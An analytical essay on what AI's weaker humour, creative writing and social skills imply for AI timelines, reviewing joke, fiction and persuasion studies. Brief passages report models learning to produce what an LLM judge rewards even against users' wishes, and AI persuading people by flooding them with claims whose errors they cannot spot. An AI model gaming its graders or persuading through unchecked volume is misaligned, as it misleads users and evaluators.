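# What persistent gaps in AI humour, creativity and social skill say about AI timelines

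## What is being forecast, and what counts as a persistent gap?

AI forecasts give dates, or odds on dates, for when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Forecasters rely heavily on measured progress, and the best measurements come from programming and mathematics, where progress has been very fast. Many observers find the same systems mediocre at humour, literary prose and handling people and businesses, which are harder to measure. People who follow AI closely disagree about how much this unevenness should change the forecasts.

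On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* It was the latest of hundreds of long-open problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. AI has done less well with jokes. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five leading language models pick the funniest of ten cards in each of 9,894 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity. All five beat chance, but their picks agreed only modestly with those of human players. In the week of Thanksgiving, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz,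 whose newsletter also covered the Riemann proof, still judged AIs "remarkably bad" at writing (*AI #196*).

The two results come from different systems. The card-game study dates from April, months before the proof, and picking a funny card is a different skill from writing a joke that makes a stranger laugh. The contrast still needs explaining, but what it implies depends first on which event someone is forecasting.

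### Three different milestones

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone might put 20% on 2028 or earlier, 50% on 2033 or earlier, and 10% on dates after 2060. The "2033" that newspapers quote is only the median, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will see the event come later than the median half the time. In November 2026 many people shortened their timelines after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, Zvi thought that some of them had moved too far and that the terms being discussed needed better definitions.

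Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, though almost everyone who uses the term defines it slightly differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, treats AGI as a minimum level of general capability that a system reaches in every area and exceeds in its areas of special strength. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI more narrowly as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. This definition deliberately excludes physical work and dealings with other people. By that standard, he judged Claude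 Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development without human researchers. Forecasters single it out because such systems might speed up every later advance. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues think that very uneven systems that excel at the right skills could transform society long before any system performs well across all skills, provided that basics such as memory and planning are good enough.

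Suppose AI stays worse than professional comedy writers until 2040 while everything else improves. On a strict floor definition, AGI has not arrived, since writing comedy is cognitive work. On OpenAI's definition it may have, because AI need only outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. AI research could still be automated, since training a model doesn't require writing comedy. Poor social skills, however, could delay transformative AI by years, because a system that cannot manage staff, suppliers and customers cannot take over most businesses. They would barely affect when AI meets Mollick's definition of AGI, which sets them aside.

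### Deciding that a gap persists

A persistent gap is a skill in which AI stays below a stated human standard over several model generations while other skills advance. Two people can look at the same outputs and disagree about whether a gap exists because they chose, for example, different human standards or different numbers of generations.

Claims about a persistent gap differ most often in which humans they compare AI with. Most adults cannot write a joke that makes a stranger laugh, so a model with mediocre jokes may already match the average adult while falling far short of a working comedian. Similarly, an AI-run café that loses money does worse than a successful café owner, but Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that most new cafés run by people also fail within a few years. He raises the same issue for AI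 research, where nobody knows whether automation needs the insight of a superstar researcher or whether very many fast but merely decent AI researchers would be enough.

The size of a gap also depends on how it is measured. The research institute Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the rubric it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. But a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so if only acceptable work counts, the models scored zero. The next generation also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

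The period matters because many gaps are short-lived. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its task set because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. In an earlier round of testing by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. A weakness that disappears in the next model deserves little weight in a forecast, and a few months of testing is too short to distinguish it from one that will last.

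The remaining choice is whether to measure an AI's lag against people (an absolute lag) or against its other skills (a relative lag). One can shrink while the other grows. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three successive models, in standard deviations above or below the average professional in each field.

| Model | Mathematics | Joke writing | Lag of jokes behind mathematics |
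|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | +1.0 | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| C | +2.5 | −1.2 | 3.7 |

The jokes improve with each model. If professional ability follows a bell curve, they climb from about the 2nd percentile of professionals to about the 12th, and at that pace they reach the professional average three models after C. Over the same period, the lag behind mathematics more than doubles. The joke column is the one to use for forecasting when AI will write usable comedy. The growing lag in the last column is a bad sign for whether progress in mathematics carries over to other skills.

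Real data rarely allow such a table. Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions in the field is whether AI improves faster at clean, well-specified tasks or at messy real-world ones, and he knows of no evaluation that can be used to answer it. The two rates have no clear common unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at algebra and 10% better at running a shop.

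### Jaggedness

AI systems perform at expert level on some tasks and poorly on others that people find easy, and researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The DeepMind preprint proposes a way to measure it that expresses every skill relative to the spread of human performance, which also offers an answer to the problem of units.

An evaluator starts by choosing a list of skills. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, writing and social-emotional skill, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. This choice already decides whether humour appears at all. The evaluator next picks a human baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and computes for each skill

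z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

Z-scores beyond a limit, such as ±3, count as the limit, so that one far superhuman skill does not dominate the rest. These z-scores make up the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J. The change in J from one model to the next shows whether the models' skills are becoming more or less uneven.

The preprint applies this to only two tests, to illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the expert average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below the human average on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, and J fell to 0.91. The deficit of a full standard deviation in visual reasoning disappeared within one generation, so on these figures it was not a persistent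 gap. For the invented models in the table, J instead rises from 0.75 to 1.30 to 1.85.

The index can mislead when skills are measured against different baselines. The Gemini example judges mathematics against experts and visual puzzles against people in general, and such a profile will look rougher or smoother depending on which skill gets the harder standard. Capping extreme scores can also hide a growing gap. If the table had two more models, scoring +4.0 and then +5.5 in mathematics and −0.8 and then −0.4 on jokes, the true lag would grow from 4.8 to 5.9, but J would fall from 1.9 to 1.7 because mathematics would count as 3 both times.

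Any single score loses still more information. A system that stands at +2 on nineteen skills and −2 on the twentieth has an excellent average of 1.8 and a J of about 0.87, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Neither number shows that one skill lies four standard deviations below the others. A system that is equally bad at everything would have a J of zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index loses information in the same way by combining some 40 benchmarks into one figure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A model can also be hopeless at humour and tact without losing points on an index that tests neither.

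### Two routes from a gap to a date

A gap can bear on a timeline as a sign that AI lacks some general ability. The jokes themselves may be unimportant, but the same lack could also hold AI back in work that is important. Wiblin's candidates for what is missing include learning from few examples, generalising far beyond the training data, and original insight, which might require a deeper model of the world than language models are now developing. If good jokes draw on the same abilities, flat jokes are an early, easily observed sign of a problem that will later slow AI research.

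The other route is through bottleneck tasks, which limit the speed of a whole process because other tasks cannot replace them. Even if AI lacks no general ability, automation is incomplete until AI can do these tasks. Wiblin argues that as AI takes over programming at AI companies, programming becomes a smaller part of what the staff do, and automation of the messy, long-running work that remains could lag by many years. Morris and colleagues point to earlier research in which engineering was the main bottleneck in machine learning. In that case, strong coders with few ideas of their own could still speed up progress considerably. Forecasters therefore need to find out which tasks are bottlenecks, and the answer may change as automation proceeds.

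The two routes lead to different conclusions when a developer works on a gap directly. Suppose a laboratory hires several hundred comedians to write and rate jokes, and its next model is funny. This removes any bottleneck in comedy writing, but it is weak evidence of a general advance, because the model may have learnt only comedy. It would be much stronger evidence if the jokes had improved as a by-product of training on other things.

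Humour is hardly a bottleneck for AI research or for most of the economy, so a gap in humour can affect a timeline forecast almost only as evidence. Gaps in social skill and in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, can matter both as evidence and as bottlenecks.

### Checks, preferences and machine judges

How much a gap reveals about AI timelines also depends on how developers trained the skill. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically and with little compute, such as code that comes with tests. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, with 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments along the way because the software rejects them, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. People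 still had to check that the theorem at the top of the file was the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so within a day, by comparing it with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

Automatic checks also allow a powerful training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. No program can certify that a joke is funny, so for such work developers use preference training, in which human or AI raters compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The model learns what raters tend to approve of, which may not be what makes a reader laugh.

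Evaluators face the same difficulty when scoring thousands of open-ended answers, and many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Wiblin describes this shift in GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions. Human experts graded the first round in September 2025. AI models graded the later rounds, and by mid-2026 they preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Wiblin suspects that a human panel would rate the model less generously, though he accepts that models have improved a great deal, since less than a year earlier AI graders had still favoured the human work. Models may also learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Zvi, finds GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's model of November 2026, very good at this, even where the user wanted something else.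 That is one commentator's impression, but it is reason enough to check any rise in a machine-graded humour score against human readers' ratings before concluding that the gap has narrowed.

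## How funny are AI systems, and how is that measured?

A claim that AI is not funny could mean that it fails to recognise jokes, cannot explain them, misjudges what an audience will like, or writes bad ones. AI systems are better at some of these tasks than others, much as many people who can recognise a good joke could never write one.

One study covers three of the four. In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players improvise a funny answer to a topic such as "a taxi driver who has awakened". Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 topics from two websites where users post answers and vote on them. For each topic, they collected the human answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write one answer each. As controls, they added a deliberately serious answer and a winning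 answer to a different topic. Four native Japanese speakers, recruited online, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. The three models then scored the same answers under the same instructions. The table gives the average funniness scores from the human raters and from GPT-4.1.

| Answer | Human raters | GPT-4.1 as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
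| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Winner from another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 |

### Recognising and explaining jokes

All three models gave the serious answers by far their lowest scores, as the GPT-4.1 column illustrates, and agreed well with people on those answers. They can therefore distinguish jokes from serious replies, but they were much worse at detecting failed jokes. People gave their lowest scores to punchlines taken from another topic, which make no sense, but the models gave them between 2.2 and 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them as highly as human answers that fit the topic. Having the form of a joke seems to have been enough for the models to give these scores.

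AI models are also worse at recognising humour in longer texts. Sakabe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Romanowski, Valois and Fukui, in which leading models picked out the funny parts of stand-up transcripts with only about 50% accuracy.

Early work on explaining and ranking jokes used *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Fettach and colleagues recount that in 2023 language models were far worse than people at ranking the captions, and a 2024 analysis of 250 million reader ratings again found systematic differences between the models' rankings and the readers'. Those models are now several generations old.

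Toplyn and Amir's *JEST* cites two later studies. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) found that full-size models explained jokes better than small ones, perhaps because the small ones had not retained the cultural references the jokes relied on. Narad and colleagues (2025) found that extra training in scientific and mathematical reasoning made models better at explaining and rating cartoon captions. Because this improvement was a by-product of other training, it is better evidence of a general advance. But explaining a joke is similar to other kinds of text analysis, so models may get better at it without writing better jokes.

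### Predicting what people will find funny

In the Oogiri study, the models' funniness ratings correlated only weakly with people's. The Spearman correlation, where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means the same order, was 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models scored answers too highly to distinguish good ones from bad. People rated the best human answers 1.33 points above the worst, while GPT-4.1 rated them only 0.18 points above. GPT-4.1 also scored all three models' answers above the winning human answers.

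The ratings of other qualities suggest that the models were responding to novelty, which their funniness scores tracked. People's funniness scores most closely tracked what the study calls empathy, meaning how relatable an answer was. For one topic, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. The winning human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", while GPT-4.1 offered "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" Raters scored the human answer 3.00 for empathy and GPT-4.1's 1.25.

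Fettach and colleagues' card game tests taste on a larger scale and with newer models. They took 4,947 rounds that people had played online for fun and gave each one twice, with the cards reshuffled, to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The models chose the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, but a crude rule based on each card's popularity would have scored 19%.

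The 18% figure is hard to judge because each round has only one human player, and nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card. If two people would agree 25% of the time, the best model is about halfway from chance to human level, but if they would agree 50% of the time, it is a fifth of the way.

The models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with the players. Some of this shared taste has little to do with the joke. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose bodily humour in 31% to 40% of its picks, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose political cards about half as often as people did. DeepSeek favoured whichever card came third. A simple statistical model given only the cards' topics and positions, without the prompt they were meant to complete, could predict over a third of the picks by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

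Toplyn and Amir reported a far more favourable result in March 2026. Their benchmark, JEST, has 80 two-sentence texts. ChatGPT wrote the opening sentences. Witscript, a joke-writing program built on a language model, wrote punchlines for most of them, and GPT-5.1 wrote plain continuations for roughly a quarter. Seven professional writers of jokes for American television then rated how funny a typical American audience would find each text, from 0 to 3. The reference score is the median rating of three of the seven. Ratings by GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 all came close to it. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 or 0.74. Their Spearman correlations were 0.76 to 0.78, about three times the best figure in the Oogiri study.

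The plain continuations could account for nearly all of this. Suppose a rater can tell jokes from non-jokes but can't tell which jokes are better, and gives every non-joke 0 and every joke 2. The three writers scored 25% of the texts 0, 20% 1, 20% 2 and 35% 3. If the texts scored 0 are exactly the non-jokes, this rater gets a kappa of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.78, level with GPT-5.1. The models may have some skill at ranking the jokes and lose points elsewhere, but we can't tell from a single score for all 80 texts. The JEST scores are therefore compatible with the weak Oogiri correlations. JEST also has newer models, English texts and raters who were estimating a general audience's reaction, and these differences may matter too.

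### How much do people agree?

Disagreement among human raters limits how closely a model can match their taste. The seven television writers, who have more than 120 years of combined experience, all gave the same rating to just 20% of the texts. The correlation between two writers' ratings averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.77. If two raters share a taste and their scores correlate at 0.50, a perfect predictor of that taste would correlate with each rater's scores at only about 0.71.

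Toplyn and Amir chose three of the seven writers as their reference panel after seeing the ratings, selecting those who had used the whole scale most evenly. This raised the average correlation between writers to 0.72, so the panel overstates how much professional writers agree. The choice changed the level of the scores more than the order of the jokes, since the panel's average ratings correlate at 0.95 with those of all seven writers.

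When all the jokes are by AI and of similar quality, people agree on which is funnier little more often than chance. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) tested a small joke-writing model by asking three people to pick the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. They were unanimous on 19 pairs (31.7%). Random choices would produce unanimity on 15 pairs (25%) on average, and on 19 or more about one time in seven. These raters were also more likely than most to agree, since they were all master's students in computer science or AI, selected from twelve candidates partly because their judgments agreed.

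An LLM judge in the same test agreed with the majority on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but random guessing would do at least this well about one time in eight. The result therefore doesn't establish that the judge can predict these people's taste better than chance.

### Machine judges and their leaderboards

The largest comparisons of AI-written jokes rely on LLM judges. For Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, nine models from 2024 and 2025 wrote jokes for 700 prompts. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared every pair of jokes on the same prompt, 25,200 pairs in all. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the results into ratings. It assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

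P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts and won 84% of its comparisons. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, came last with about 6%. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, chose the same winner as the first judge 83% of the time. On each set of prompts, it ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order.

This stability shows that the judges have a consistent preference, but the human check doesn't establish whether audiences share it. Three people voted on 90 pairs, and Ajayi and Mitra report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, which would normally indicate moderate agreement beyond chance. But each vote was recorded as the name of the winning model. Because there were nine names, the calculation put the probability of a chance match at about one in nine, although each pair had only two possible winners. People voting at random would agree half the time and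 score about (0.50 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) = 0.44. The alpha of 0.41 reported for HumorGen probably has the same cause, because its votes were so divided that alpha would be below 0.1 if they were coded as two-way choices.

The leaderboard is also partly circular. HumorGen-7B came third on the broader set of prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its developers had trained it on jokes ranked highly by Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the tournament's main judge. HumorGen-7B may be funnier than Gemini, or it may have learnt to produce jokes that this judge ranks highly. The second judge also ranked it well, but that is weak evidence that it is funnier if language models share preferences that people don't. Simple self-preference doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Llama ranked its own jokes eighth of nine.

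HumorRank contains no jokes written by people, so it cannot measure how far any model is from a human standard. It may still be a reasonable guide to which of two very different models writes better jokes.

### Writing new jokes

In the Oogiri table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models, scored 0.11 points below the human answers with average votes, about a sixth of a standard deviation. It scored 0.76 points below the winners, or roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Its answers were almost as novel as the average human ones. Among the five other qualities, it trailed the winners most in empathy.

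The comparison with the winners puts the models at a disadvantage, because each winning answer had beaten at least nine others, and on one of the websites at least 99, whereas the model had one attempt. The average answers came from hobbyists on comedy websites, who are probably funnier than most adults.

The models also worked from a short instruction to be funny, which may not bring out their best. In a 2023 study that the HumorGen paper cites, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and 90% of them repeated the same 25 templates. A bare request for a joke tends to return the most familiar ones. Kim and Chilton's *HumorSkills* instead splits the task of captioning Instagram pictures into steps. GPT-4o describes the picture in detail and suggests comic angles and social conflicts that resemble the scene, such as a break-up or a group project gone wrong. GPT-3.5, an older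 model trained on 80 popular captions, then writes 30 candidates, and a ranking model keeps five.

Thirty-two young fans of such captions, recruited at a university, rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing that AI was involved. Plain GPT-4o averaged 2.06, the system 2.27, and the five most upvoted human captions for each picture 2.35. The system therefore closed almost three quarters of the gap between plain GPT-4o and the human captions. The remaining difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), but that doesn't show the two were equally funny. All three averages were below 3, which meant "somewhat funny". In further tests, the system also beat plain GPT-4o on ordinary snapshots and museum art, which had no human captions for comparison.

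The ranking step matters because writing well depends partly on taste. A comedian writes many jokes and discards most of them. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of 30 is about two standard deviations above their average. A judge whose ratings correlate with the audience's at r captures only the fraction r of that gain. In the Oogiri study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers averaged 1.80 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.17. Picking the answer it rated highest out of 30 would raise its score to only about 2.05. With a judge at r = 0.75, the score would reach about 2.9, above the human winners' 2.56. These estimates are rough because the correlation comes from many kinds of answer rather than from 30 attempts at one topic. But they suggest that a model could already be producing very good jokes without being able to identify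 them.

JEST offers some support for this. The television writers did not know where the texts came from, and nearly all the jokes among them came from Witscript, which follows joke-writing procedures devised by a human expert. By majority vote, the full panel of seven rated 18% of the 80 texts "very funny", and the three judges chosen from it rated 35% that way. All three gave top marks to a joke that begins with the news that couples who laugh together tend to stay together, and continues, "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof." Toplyn, who created Witscript, and Amir had selected the texts to cover the whole range of funniness, so the percentages don't measure how often the program succeeds. But the professionals did judge some AI jokes good enough to get a laugh from a studio audience.

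Direct comparisons with professionals are scarcer and older. Kim and Chilton describe a 2025 study of live improvised comedy by Winters and Van der Stockt, in which audiences only slightly preferred the comedians' own jokes to GPT-4's. The comedians chose which of GPT-4's jokes to use and performed them, so the response to GPT-4's jokes also depended on human taste and delivery.

### The size of the gap and its trend

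Kim and Chilton report that crowd workers in 2024 rated ChatGPT's jokes above those of other crowd workers, so there may have been no gap between AI and ordinary people even then. In the Oogiri results, the best model of mid-2025 scored slightly below a typical hobbyist and one standard deviation below contest winners. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for professional comedy writers.

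The trend is harder to establish. The change from 25 repeated templates in 2023 to nearly average Oogiri answers in 2025 suggests progress, but the tasks, languages and audiences also changed, so the results don't give a rate of improvement. Only JEST tested successive versions on the same material, and the scores barely moved, at 0.73 for GPT-5, 0.74 for GPT-5.1 and 0.73 for GPT-5.3. However, these three models are closely related, and their margins of error are about 0.1 either way. A rater without taste could also score 0.75 on the test, which leaves little room for it to show an improvement in taste.

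All the comparisons of AI-written with human-written jokes used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the newest model in any of the studies covered here is GPT-5.3. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of good amateurs, and we would need to know that before calling the gap persistent. Researchers could test this by giving each new generation of models the same Oogiri topics, with several attempts per topic, and having a new human audience rate the answers alongside the same human ones.

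## How do AI systems do at creative and social work?

Researchers have tested AI's fiction better than its jokes. They have given trained writers and language models the same assignment, then asked experts to choose between the results without knowing who wrote what. Only one test of social skill, on persuasion, is of similar quality. All of these tests cover short work, either a page of prose or a 15-minute conversation. For work that lasts weeks or months, there is less evidence, and the results look much worse for AI.

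### Blind tests of fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models followed detailed instructions about content to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared a human passage with an AI one and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online panel.

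For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training) on each author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures look more dramatic because they are odds ratios. For the quality of prompted AI, the experts' ratio was 0.13, which sounds like an eightfold preference for human writing. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and with only two passages each of these is the inverse of the other. If readers choose the AI passage a fraction p of the time, the odds ratio is

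(p ÷ (1 − p))².

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means p is about 27%, or fewer than three human wins for every AI win. The table's figures for prompted AI come from this formula, which also reproduces the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned models.

Experts clearly preferred human writing to writing from prompted AI, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI's writing. On quality, the preference for fine-tuned AI was small, at 58% with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% after it. That paper also has 28 writers imitating 50 authors, so the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

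The second paper also reports the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with each other more about the quality of prompted AI writing, with a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers, who barely agreed more often than chance. Because the general readers' tastes varied so widely, their 57% preference was only a slight overall leaning and doesn't show that AI had met a popular standard of good prose.

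Elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning used to draw out what a model can do) made more difference here than for the captions in the humour studies. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author, and having more of an author's text to train on did not improve the results. This suggests that fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's voice more than it taught GPT-4o how to write. If so, the prompted model wrote weak prose by default but was able to write better.

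The fine-tuned models had an unfair advantage because they had trained on an author's complete works, whereas the human writers received the same prompt as the ordinary models. That training should help with style more than with quality, and the AI's lead was indeed much larger on style. The task was also to imitate an existing voice, so the experiments did not test the ability to find a new one, which may be the hardest part of literary writing.

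### Plots and longer works

The experiments also show little about inventing a story, because the instructions specified what should happen in each passage. *StoryScope* (2026) examines invention using 10,272 prompts, each with one story by a human author and one by each of five language models. It describes every story by 304 narrative features. A classifier using only these features could still tell human from AI stories after editing for style, scoring 93.9% on a measure that gives both kinds equal weight. The human stories were also more unusual, averaging the 71st percentile of rarity, compared with the 49th for the AI stories, which tended to resemble one another.

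*StoryScope* measures how stories differ, not how good they are, but it suggests that the fine-tuning result is narrower than it looked. Training on one author's books can improve a model's sentences, but a page written from someone else's outline would not show whether the model also makes poor choices of plot and character.

Long works are harder to assess. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet sustain a narrative over thousands of words without human help. *StoryScope* recounts that in March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, amid allegations that AI had generated about 78% of it. In May, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). If these allegations are true, AI text has already satisfied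 professional editors and prize judges. But the credited authors might have chosen among many AI drafts and rewritten them heavily, so neither case would show what a model can do alone.

### Is model prose getting worse?

Some complaints in 2026 were that language models were getting worse at writing. That autumn, the start-up investor Y Combinator advertised for companies that could make models write better. Its notice, by Jared Friedman, claims that models' writing has declined as they have improved at code and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reproduces the notice, which offers no measurements. Friedman was also describing a business opportunity, which gave him some reason to put the problem strongly.

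Fogarty reports one measurement, from a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that the word "I'd" appeared in far more of the newer models' answers. The style did change, but readers could like or dislike the change. Zvi's low opinion of AI writing is an impression too, though he reads a great deal of it.

Model prose remains recognisable. *Frontier models need only one text* used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories, and found that leading models of late 2026 can identify AI text about as well as specialised detectors. They can also name the laboratory whose model wrote a text, though less reliably for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A recognisable voice can annoy people who read it every day, even if no single page is worse for it.

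In the 2025 experiment, expert readers liked passages less when a detector rated them as more obviously AI-written, but this affected general readers' preferences much less. Clichés and similar features explained only about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' preferences. The researchers' measurements did not capture what else the experts disliked. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of AI writing, and the detector caught only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones.

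Some critics might be marking prose down because they know that AI wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested for this prejudice by showing about 250 readers short fiction labelled as human work, labelled as AI work or unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. But with only about 85 readers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest prejudice, so it gives no strong reason to dismiss or accept the critics' complaints.

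The blind comparisons include only models from 2024, so they cannot show whether AI writing has got worse since then. Measurements support the claim that AI prose was poor by expert standards in 2024, but the evidence for a later decline is limited to impressions. A direct test would give the same prompts to models from 2024 and 2026 and ask readers to compare the results blind.

### Persuading a stranger

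AI systems have had a much clearer success at one social task, persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

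The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Ordinary people from an online panel moved it 4.7 points. The top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament moved it 7.2 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

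Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still about four points below the AI's. None of the 275 people whose individual effects were estimated across the first two experiments scored above the AI's average.

The AI's lead came from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well for both people and AI. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly couldn't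 tell which claims were false.

The AI won when it could flood people with facts, and without that flood, it still matched some of the best debaters in the world after a day of coaching. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on more obviously social methods (stories, shared values or listening), but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. There is no sign of a deficit in the AI's social skill, at least in short text exchanges with strangers.

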